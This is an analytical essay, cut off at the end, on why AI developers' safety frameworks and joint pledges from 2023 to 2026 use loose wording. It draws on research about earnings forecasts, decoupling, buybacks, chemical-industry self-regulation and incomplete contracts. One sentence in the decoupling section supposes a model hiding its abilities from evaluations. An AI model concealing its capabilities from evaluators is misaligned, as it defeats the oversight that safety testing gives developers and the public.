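AI developers' safety promises are harder to check than earnings forecasts, which weakens the comparison. Accountants audit a company's annual earnings, whereas an AI developer often writes the safety test, runs it and reports the score itself. Stocken, who studied biased earnings forecasts, told Knowledge at Wharton that managers were less likely to manipulate a forecast when they were more likely to be exposed. If AI executives behave similarly, they probably have more freedom to slant their promises than the managers in these studies had to slant their forecasts.

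Companies also report earnings every quarter, so over ten years investors get 40 chances to compare a company's forecasts with its results, whereas a promise to halt training may be tested once or never. Even with that much practice, professional analysts' forecasts ended up well below the earnings companies reported, which is discouraging for people who read a new safety framework once a year.

Researchers could not simply repeat the insider-trading test on AI developers either. They would need about 280 good-news and 280 bad-news statements to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in Choi and colleagues' sample, and only about a dozen companies have safety frameworks. They would also have to decide which statements were good news. Shareholders generally agree that higher earnings are good, but a promise to halt training might please officials and alarm investors, or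 it might reassure both. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay.

The accounting research also covers numbers better than it covers words, which make up most of a safety framework. *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements* points out that researchers often overlook qualitative statements and forecasts of anything other than earnings. Chuk, Matsumoto and Miller (2013) found that 37 of 49 recent studies of company forecasts used the same commercial database, whose contents differ systematically from companies' own press releases. This makes the percentages less reliable than the sample sizes suggest.

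The biggest difference between an earnings forecast and a promise to halt training is how much the company controls. Earnings depend on customers, competitors and the wider economy, so even an honest manager may need to give a wide range. A promise to halt training concerns the developer's own conduct. The developer may not know when a model will become dangerous, or which test would show it, and that part of the promise resembles a forecast. But it can decide today who will have the authority to halt training and how quickly that person must act. Uncertainty about the technology is a reasonable excuse for a vague trigger, but a much weaker one for not saying who must act and by when.

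## When formal policy and practice come apart

A developer can name the executive who will halt training and set a deadline, but never give that executive the power to do it. Sociologists call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does. The idea comes from Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* describes such gaps as a normal way for organizations to survive.

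### Policies that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why formal programs and procedures kept spreading even though researchers kept finding that people ignored them. They argued that outsiders treat certain policies as the mark of a proper organization. A company with a safety department looks responsible and can answer a charge of negligence, whether or not the department makes anything safer. Organizations that adopt the expected policies find it easier to attract money and support.

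The policy an organization is expected to adopt may fit its daily work badly, and close inspection would only create a public record of failures. So managers inspect lightly, leave the work to professionals, and avoid collecting figures that might embarrass them. They also make goals "ambiguous or vacuous". Hospitals, for example, commit to treating patients, which is easier to show than curing them. Everyone involved maintains confidence by assuming good faith and overlooking oddities.

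Meyer and Rowan expected larger gaps between policy and practice where outsiders can't easily judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but it is hard to prove that a school has produced a defective graduate. AI safety is probably closer to the school's case, since a model could go a year without causing a disaster either because it was safe or by chance.

### Talk, action and purpose

The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that an organization often faces demands it can't meet all at once, so it may satisfy one group with talk and another with action. In his view, talking about caution can make it easier to act incautiously, because the people who wanted caution have already received something. He didn't think this was always bad, since an organization that answers to people who disagree may have no consistent way to satisfy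 them all.

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In the first, an organization doesn't carry out its policy. In the second, it carries out the policy, but the policy does little to achieve its stated goal. They thought the second kind was becoming more common as auditors and other outsiders pressed organizations to do what they had promised. An AI developer would fit the second kind if it ran every evaluation on its published list, on schedule, but none of them would catch a model that was hiding its abilities.

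Vague wording helps in all these cases, though in different ways. A developer that promises only "regular" evaluations can run very few of them without creating a visible gap between policy and practice. To that extent vagueness substitutes for decoupling, because the company doesn't have to depart from a policy that permits almost anything.

The kind of hypocrisy Brunsson describes only requires talk vague enough to avoid flatly contradicting a company's actions. A statement like "We advance the frontier responsibly" can reassure people who want caution while the product team continues as before.

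When a company carries out a policy that doesn't work, the vagueness that helps the company is in the policy's goal. An auditor could confirm that every promised evaluation took place, but without a definition of "safe", nobody can show that the evaluations failed to make the model safe. Exact procedures don't solve this problem and may make it harder to notice.

### Pay plans that paid nothing

The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac measured decoupling across hundreds of companies. From the late 1970s, many American companies adopted long-term incentive plans under pressure from investors. The plans were supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests, but in 54 percent of cases, the company never granted any shares under the plan.

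In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) found that companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance were especially likely to adopt long-term incentive plans and then not use them. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans than later ones, which may have wanted mainly to look as if they were controlling executive pay.

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, studied more than 400 companies over ten years and found that the stock market could react favorably to a plan that the company never put into practice. Adopting a plan for show also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board, which is arguably worse than leaving the plan unused. If AI companies behave similarly, an empty safety policy could do harm by making a stronger one seem unnecessary.

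### Buybacks that never happened

When a company announces a share buyback, its board has authorized it to buy some of its own stock. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examined buybacks at 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. A plan typically gave the number of shares and the source of the money but didn't say when the company would buy. A company could therefore buy nothing for years without clearly breaking its word.

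In an average year with a stock repurchase plan outstanding, a company bought only 9 percent of the shares available under the plan. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2007) cites an estimate that 43 percent of companies had fallen short of their targets after three years. It also cites a study of 2,297 companies in which 27 percent bought no shares within four years.

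Westphal and Zajac found that companies that had announced stock buybacks bought back less when the chief executive had more power over the board. Their measures of that power included how many directors had joined the board after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired it. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that hadn't followed through, which suggests that directors learn from one another that a company can safely announce a buyback without carrying it out.

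Companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, carried out less of their plans, which is evidence against the hope that big investors will enforce promises. Westphal and Zajac suggest that these investors are easier to satisfy with symbols because they find it hard to sell their large stakes and like formal signs of good management.

These effects were statistically significant but small. By the study's estimates, a typical increase in the chief executive's power (one standard deviation) reduced buying by about 0.4 percentage points a year, compared with the average of 9. Most of the variation must have had other causes. A company might need the cash for a lawsuit, or find that its shares had become too expensive. The finance professor David Ikenberry, quoted in *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), accepts that some companies announce buybacks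 they never plan to make, but says such cases are rare.

Share prices typically rose by about 3 percent after a buyback announcement, according to Simkovic. In separate research, Westphal and Zajac report that investors didn't become more skeptical of new buyback plans as evidence of unfinished ones built up. Ordinary investors could hardly have checked whether a company followed through, because until 2004 companies didn't have to disclose how many shares they had bought back.

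### Faking and muddling

A gap between policy and practice can arise without anyone intending it. Donal Crilly, Maurizio Zollo and Morten Hansen argued this in *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), based on 359 interviews with managers and outside stakeholders of 17 multinational companies. The companies faced similar pressure to behave responsibly but departed from their policies for different reasons. When outsiders knew much less than the company did, managers tended to depart from policy on purpose if they thought it served their interests. Gaps tended to emerge without a plan when outsiders wanted conflicting things, because managers disagreed about what the company was supposed to be doing.

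Both conditions apply to AI developers, since outsiders know little about what happens inside them, and investors, officials and staff want different things. The theory therefore can't show whether a particular gap between policy and practice is deliberate. OpenAI's failure to give its Superalignment team anything close to 20 percent of its computing power could have been deliberate, but it also looks like confusion, since apparently nobody told the team how to calculate the figure.

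An outsider might learn more from how managers respond when someone points out a gap between policy and practice than from the gap itself. Managers who had merely improvised should be fairly willing to agree on a definition and a date, while those who were pretending to comply have a reason to keep the commitment vague.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on documents they had published by the end of 2024.

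Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent of the 480 decisions. The whole team then settled the rest. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so this rate is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers cite the commitments' ambiguity as a core source of disagreement. Since people who had spent months with the text sometimes disagreed about what counted as keeping a commitment, the companies may not have known either.

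The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, and Apple scored lowest, at 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. This resembles the pattern in executive pay, where companies that adopted plans later were more likely to do so for show. But the first group also included most of the leading developers, which publish more about their models in general.

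Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores don't show that the companies' security was bad, because a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses and some of the signatories mostly don't develop models.

Some high scores are no more informative. Most companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many of them don't make models that produce either. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to the same government consortium, but only seven got credit for a forum that actually shares information about risks. Joining the consortium was the kind of conformity Meyer and Rowan described, since companies could easily display their membership while doing very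 little.

The commitment to "empowering trust and safety teams" was especially hard to score. Wang and colleagues required evidence that a company had such a team and had given it adequate resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. They were more lenient about protecting children. Meta got the point for working with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some sexual exploitation. A company can therefore get credit for carrying out a policy while undermining its purpose elsewhere.

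The main limitation of Wang and colleagues' scoring is that companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments. A company that kept the other seven without publicly reporting it would score zero on them. A company might also score a point for a well-written page about a team with no power. Wang and colleagues also can't tell whether the commitments changed what companies did.

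### The July 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts used evidence available by June 3, mostly public documents, and survey responses from five of the companies. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

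| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It was the weakest area across the industry.

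The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Those pledges would have been the most burdensome to keep. Meanwhile, these four companies and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

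Dropping a pledge is different from decoupling, though. A company whose policy and practice don't match can change either one, and Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. The reviewers call such changes "moving goalposts". That seems a fair description of what happened to the promises, but a company that openly lowers a standard has at least told people what to expect, unlike one that keeps the standard and ignores it.

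The institute found more typical gaps between policy and practice at Meta and xAI. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, according to the index, but has enforced an agreement that stops someone from criticizing the company. xAI has thresholds but no procedure for how crossing one affects the decision to release a model.

The grades deserve some caution. The institute can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true, so a company with excellent paperwork could outscore a safer one that publishes less. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to Axios that the method penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models. The finding that companies weakened their pledges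 depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new versions.

### How an empty policy can become binding

A policy adopted for show may still change what a company does. Meyer and Rowan noticed that people who keep up an organization's façade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. For example, a safety officer appointed to impress officials may take the job seriously and hire others who do.

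Such people need support from someone the chief executive can't overrule. In the buyback study, companies with more independent boards followed through more. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group. While they keep that power, they can go ahead despite the group's objections, even if those objections embarrass them.

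Outside raters may also help. The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing grades will put reputational pressure on companies, and its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, though he has an obvious interest in thinking so. Filling in a survey also takes little effort, and xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, didn't answer this one.

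There is better evidence for compulsory disclosure. From early 2004, American companies had to report each quarter how many of their own shares they had bought every month and how many they could still buy. The rule didn't require them to buy any. Simkovic followed 365 buybacks announced in 2004 and found that companies completed 80.3 percent of the average program within 20 months, compared with 62.6 percent in earlier research. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier figures came from estimates or from companies that volunteered their data. But companies that had kept their promises were presumably more willing to volunteer, so the true improvement may have been larger.

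This worked partly because buyback plans already contained a number, so readers could compare how many shares a company had bought with how many it had announced. A similar rule would have helped the public check a promise to give a safety team a fixed number of chips each quarter, but it would have helped much less with a promise to "empower" the team.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and follow them, including any commitments they made mainly to look responsible. But this requirement, like the law's ban on misleading statements, also gives developers a reason to remove exact promises.

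## Why joint pledges settle on loose wording

A developer that writes its own safety framework has to satisfy only its own departments. A joint pledge, usually signed at a government's invitation, has to suit companies that compete with one another and disagree about the risks. Each additional signer can make the wording looser, even if nobody involved wants to mislead the public.

### Five firms and one sentence

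Suppose five developers are negotiating how long outside experts will get to test a new model before its release. The longest periods they would accept are 0, 7, 14, 30 and 60 days.

| Text of the pledge | Firms that sign |
|---|---|
| "At least 60 days of outside testing" | 1 |
| "At least 30 days" | 2 |
| "At least 14 days" | 3 |
| "At least 7 days" | 4 |
| "At least 0 days" | 5 |
| "Outside testing where appropriate" | 5 |

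The only exact requirement that all five firms would sign is 0 days of outside testing, and no government would hold a signing ceremony for a pledge that requires nothing. All five would also sign "outside testing where appropriate," which looks much better. Each firm can read "appropriate" to mean whatever it would accept, whether that is 60 days or no testing at all. If each firm already tests for as long as it would accept, the loose pledge changes no firm's conduct.

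But on those assumptions, an exact pledge with fewer signers changes nothing either, because the three firms that would sign up to 14 days already test for at least that long. A joint pledge changes conduct only if firms will do more together than they would alone. That is plausible if they cut testing short mainly for fear that a rival will overtake them. Suppose each firm would add up to 10 days if all its rivals had to meet the same standard. All five would then sign a pledge requiring 10 days, and testing would rise from 0 to 10 days at the least careful firm and from 7 to 10 at the next. The loose wording can't produce this improvement, because firms can't use it to tell whether their rivals have added anything.

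Loose wording therefore gets firms to sign by giving up the main advantage of signing jointly. The careful firms may sign anyway, since the pledge requires little of them and refusing would look odd. But the public then sees the firm that tests for 60 days make the same promise as the firm that doesn't test at all.

### The least enthusiastic party

The political scientist Arild Underdal described this problem in 1980, in a study of fishing agreements in the Northeast Atlantic. Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program" holds that if an agreement needs every important party, and the parties judge it only on its own merits, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party accepts.

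Both conditions matter because negotiators can sometimes avoid them, either by going ahead without the holdouts or by adding something to the agreement that makes a holdout want to sign. If large customers bought only from signers, for instance, the firm that would otherwise accept only 0 days might agree to 14.

By the 1990s, some scholars had noticed that countries comply with most of their treaties and concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. They blamed many of the breaches on ambiguous texts or a lack of means. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* that countries may comply because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it makes its members act very differently than they would have without it. Deep agreements give members more reason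 to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

All five firms in the example would comply perfectly with any version they signed, so a compliance rate of 100 percent wouldn't show whether the pledge had worked. Effective and ineffective pledges can both have high compliance, and telling them apart requires an estimate of what the signers would have done without the pledge. The scores that Wang and colleagues gave companies on their 2023 White House commitments have this limitation, even for the companies near the top.

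### What happened in the chemical industry

The best-studied joint pledge is Responsible Care, a program for chemical manufacturers. The industry's American trade association created it in the late 1980s in response to a December 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to join and accept ten guiding principles and, later, six codes listing more than a hundred management practices. The codes listed what companies should have procedures for, but companies could generally set their own targets. In its early years the program had no compulsory outside audits, and the association didn't expel members for falling short.

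*Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) followed about 3,600 facilities owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, to study the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. It used the toxic emissions that American plants must report, weighted the chemicals by how harmful they are, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Companies that joined the program tended to be dirtier than their peers already, and after it started they improved more slowly than nonmembers.

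Members weren't a random sample, so the slower improvement may partly reflect other differences between the companies. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a similar result with different methods in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They estimated that taking part in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside it. One possible reason is that membership protected companies from pressure that would otherwise have made them clean up.

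The same two researchers estimated that the program did much better on accidents, cutting their likelihood at a member's plant by more than two-thirds. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbors. A weakly enforced pledge may therefore work when members mostly need to learn from one another, but fail when they need to give something up. If that carries over to AI, a loose joint pledge might help developers protect their models from theft, but do less to delay a profitable model that endangers other people.

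*Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade-association programs, including Responsible Care. Programs without a credible threat of expulsion tended to attract the heavier polluters, who had the most to gain from a respectable label. The forestry industry's program, which had expelled members, avoided this.

Responsible Care began requiring independent certification in the mid-2000s. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* that how much an audit helps depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less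 likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

### Four joint pledges on AI

AI developers have signed at least four prominent joint pledges since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives the title of the September 2026 pledge as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers for AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) provides the official text and signers of the November declaration.

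| Pledge | Companies that signed | What is most exact | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July; eight more in September; Apple in 2024 | Most promises cover models more powerful than a named group that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Companies will publish a report on each significant new model. | Who does the outside testing, how long it lasts and what a bad result leads to |
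| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai); four more later | Each company will publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. | Where each company sets its thresholds, and when outside evaluation is "appropriate" |
| Joint Commitment, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An independent outsider will assess the company's controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. | Who counts as independent, what the auditor examines and when |
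| Paris declaration, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia, with nine governments | Developers will have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training. | When outside evaluation is "appropriate", and every date |

The Seoul text is the most demanding in one respect, because its signers promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, so companies with very different ideas of danger could all sign.

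The deadline in the Seoul text left much less room for interpretation, so anyone could list the companies that were late. In March 2025, soon after the deadline, METR counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then.

### The accord of September 2026

The Joint Commitment runs to fewer than 400 words, according to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (New Vision, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the commitment calls for. First, a company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems "in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, a committee of independent directors oversees everyone involved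 and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

On paper, the duty to use an outside auditor is firmer than any wording about outsiders in the Seoul text. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or limit the audit to the controls that work best. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the evidence from Gujarat suggests the concern is sound.

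Some of the signers had backed more specific measures two weeks earlier, none of which made it into the accord. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI supported a bill in Congress to require frontier developers to let outside evaluators into their development process. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted such evaluators to have access similar to an employee's. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, proposed that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release.

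Underdal's law would explain that if at least one signer objected to each proposal. Meta is an obvious candidate. According to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the accord. He called it a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), but Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting and didn't sign.

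The loose text has other explanations. According to Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, Zuckerberg began thinking about the pledge at a state dinner only the week before. A week is hardly long enough for six companies to agree on auditing standards. Trump, the host, may also have been the least enthusiastic party. He opposes federal legislation on AI and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the pact deliberately light-touch.

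The companies' earlier proposals also weren't promises to act alone; OpenAI, for example, had backed a law that would bind its rivals too. A company can sincerely support a strict rule for everyone but decline to follow it alone, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause. A joint pledge should in principle solve that problem, but only if its wording lets each company tell whether the others are keeping it.

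### "Where appropriate" in Paris

The Paris declaration closely resembles the invented sentence about outside testing. Developers commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could read this as requiring nothing beyond what it already does.

A reasonable defense of the wording is that the signers are so different. Synthesia makes videos with AI, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face hosts other people's models. Requiring a fixed number of days of testing for biological-weapons risks would make little sense for most of them. But the text could have set an exact duty for the few signers that train the most capable models and a lighter one for the rest. Instead, Anthropic and Mistral, which were at opposite ends of the Future of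 Life Institute's July index, accepted the same sentence.

Elsewhere the declaration is stricter, and its signers commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognize, along with independent evaluation. How much this requires depends on whether those authorities have set any standards. The signers only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing information about incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

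### When an exact text loses signatures

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is far more detailed than any of the four pledges. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and sets deadlines for an initial report on a serious incident. These deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some harms to people's health.

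Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. This fits the example, in which a more exact text has fewer signers, and it makes it less surprising that Meta helped draft a much looser accord a year later. But precision may not have been the main obstacle, since Meta complained about how much the code demanded and xAI objected particularly to its copyright rules.

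The code also lost fewer signatures than the example would suggest. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign, and signing gives them a simpler way to show that they comply, so refusing was much less attractive than walking away from a voluntary pledge. In Underdal's terms, the companies weren't judging the code only on its merits.

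Splitting the code into chapters also helped. If xAI had been forced to accept all of the code or none of it, the EU might have lost the company's signature on safety because of a dispute about copyright.

### Starting loose and tightening later

Supporters of loose pledges argue that they get everyone to take part, and that the parties can add details once they trust one another. The ozone agreements are a good example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required countries to take "appropriate measures" but set no targets for cutting the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol committed its members to halving their use of the main ones by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to phase them out completely.

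The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so it didn't rely on goodwill alone. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom also questioned the general strategy, arguing that a group can achieve deeper cooperation if its keenest members set the terms first and admit others later. In the five-firm example, the two most careful firms would agree on 30 days and then invite the rest, who would have to accept that standard to join.

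AI pledges became tighter between 2023 and 2024. The Seoul pledge added thresholds, a deadline and a promise not to develop a model whose risks a company couldn't control, and companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined. California later made the frameworks promised in Seoul a legal requirement. Nobody can show that the state would have acted differently without the pledge, but lawmakers had an easier job because many developers already had a framework to publish.

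After that, the sequence fits the argument less well. Neither of the 2026 pledges requires thresholds or repeats the Seoul promise about stopping. Anthropic's current policy makes no promise to delay when a close rival has weaker safeguards, which is in tension with the Seoul promise. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text let each company define its own thresholds.

The membership hasn't grown steadily either. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four pledges. Google and Meta signed the first three but not the Paris declaration, while Microsoft signed all but the September accord. AI developers have mostly started again with a new host and a new text, whereas the countries that agreed on the ozone layer kept amending the same agreement. The Paris declaration mentions the Seoul commitments only in a list of earlier efforts.

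The best evidence of later tightening came in December 2026, about nine weeks after the September accord. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that all six signers had agreed to dates. By December 31, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

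The new dates are a real improvement, and the six companies might never have agreed to them in September. On January 1, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the new commitments are still voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish. A company can meet the deadline by hiring a friendly firm on December 31 to examine one well-tested safeguard.

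## Contracts left open on purpose

Six rival AI companies may settle for loose wording because they would not all sign anything more precise. But two firms with good lawyers and a court to enforce their private contract also leave important terms open, sometimes even when an exact term would be easy to write. Economists call an agreement that leaves some duties or circumstances unspecified an incomplete contract.

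One reason to leave a contract vague is to save money. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, describe vague terms as a way to move spending from drafting to litigation. Suppose an exact clause takes $100,000 of lawyers' time, while a vague one takes none but carries a 2 percent chance of a $1 million lawsuit. The vague clause is cheaper, at an average of $20,000, but the exact clause would be cheaper if the chance of a lawsuit were above 10 percent. By this reasoning, a developer has a better excuse for being vague about remote emergencies than about a threshold it expects to reach next year.

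### Clauses that reveal bad news

Asking for a clause can also reveal private information. Suppose a developer sells a hospital a year's access to a model, and only the developer knows how likely it is to withdraw the model for safety reasons. A clause covering withdrawal would cost the developer $50,000 to draft and would save it from a $1 million dispute if it withdrew the model.

With a 10 percent chance of withdrawal, the clause saves the developer $100,000 on average. But if the hospital takes a request for the clause as a sign of trouble and pays $200,000 less, the developer does better not to ask. A developer with a 40 percent chance of withdrawal would save $400,000 on average and would still ask, so the hospital is right to be suspicious of the request.

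Spier (1992), in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling*, proves that if clauses cost something to write or enforce, contracts are more incomplete when one side has private information than when both sides know everything. Someone who proposes a detailed prenuptial agreement may worry about seeming to expect a divorce.

Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, advises lawyers to choose the vague term if it would give them a material strategic advantage, or if the precise one would reveal confidential information or send a negative signal.

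Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, find the signaling explanation plausible but incomplete. If everyone avoids a clause for fear of how it looks, avoiding it no longer distinguishes anyone, and they all pay for the extra disputes. Merging companies also bargain openly over what happens if the deal fails. Pfizer's agreement to buy Wyeth, for example, included a $4.5 billion fee that Pfizer could pay to walk away. Companies afraid to mention failure would presumably avoid that subject too, although discussing why a deal might fail could be more awkward than discussing the fee.

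An AI developer might have the same fear. The first company to publish an exact rule for halting automated AI research could alarm investors, who might conclude that it expects to need the rule soon. But if a law required every developer to publish such a rule, publishing one would reveal nothing about any of them. So if this fear is why developers are vague, it is a reason to require a rule from all of them.

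### When some conduct can't be checked

An exact clause can also damage the parts of an agreement that nobody can enforce. The economist Rasmusen describes a salesman whose contract requires 40 hours a week and ties his pay to his sales. The employer can't observe how much time the salesman spends helping his colleagues, so he spends none. The employer might do better to stop tying pay to sales, even though sales are easy to measure.

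In *Fairness and Incentives in a Multitask Principal-Agent Model*, Fehr and Schmidt found this pattern in an experiment where a contract could cover only one of two tasks. Almost all workers paid by the piece for that task neglected the other. Workers whose employers said only that they might pay a bonus put a lot of effort into both.

Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that when a contract can't cover some conduct, it is often best to leave other conduct unspecified too, even if a court could verify it. Rasmusen explains that a party vulnerable to bad behavior can use the open term as a threat.

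Suppose a developer hires an outside laboratory to test its models, and no court could tell whether the laboratory was thorough. Careless work saves the laboratory 3, and next year's contract is worth 5 to it. If the developer has guaranteed that contract, the laboratory gains 3 by being careless. If the developer has left renewal open and would drop a careless laboratory, being careless leaves the laboratory 2 worse off.

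This depends on the developer wanting thorough tests. A developer that wanted an easy pass could get one by threatening not to renew the auditor's contract, as the plants in Gujarat may have done. The public would then be safer with an auditor on a fixed term that the developer couldn't cut short. Whether a provision should stay open therefore depends on who has the discretion and what they want.

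### Vague escape clauses in company takeovers

A "material adverse change" clause usually lets the buyer in a takeover back out of the deal if the target company's business deteriorates badly between signing and completion, which can be months apart. The parties could easily set a numerical threshold for this. When a private equity firm bought Goodman Global for $2.65 billion, for example, the contract required Goodman to earn at least $255 million in 2007, before interest, taxes and certain accounting charges. Choi and Triantis report that such thresholds are rare, although commentators called for them after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again after the financial crisis.

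Choi and Triantis propose that vague clauses can work better than precise ones because they are expensive to litigate. Saving on drafting costs is a poor explanation for vagueness when billions of dollars are at stake and the relevant figure is already in the accounts.

In their example, a business is worth $100 million to the buyer and $80 million to the seller. Before the sale closes, the seller can spend $40 million on things like customer relations and staff morale, which a court can't easily verify. Without that spending, the business is worth only $50 million to the buyer and $40 million to the seller. The $40 million is worth spending because it preserves $50 million of value for the buyer. The table shows what the seller would receive, after subtracting any spending, under a contract with a price of $100 million.

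| Buyer's right to walk away | Seller spends the $40 million | Seller doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $100 million |
| If an exact measure, right 75 percent of the time, shows a decline | $60 million | $62.5 million |
| If a court, right 60 percent of the time, finds a "material adverse change" | $60 million | $50 million |

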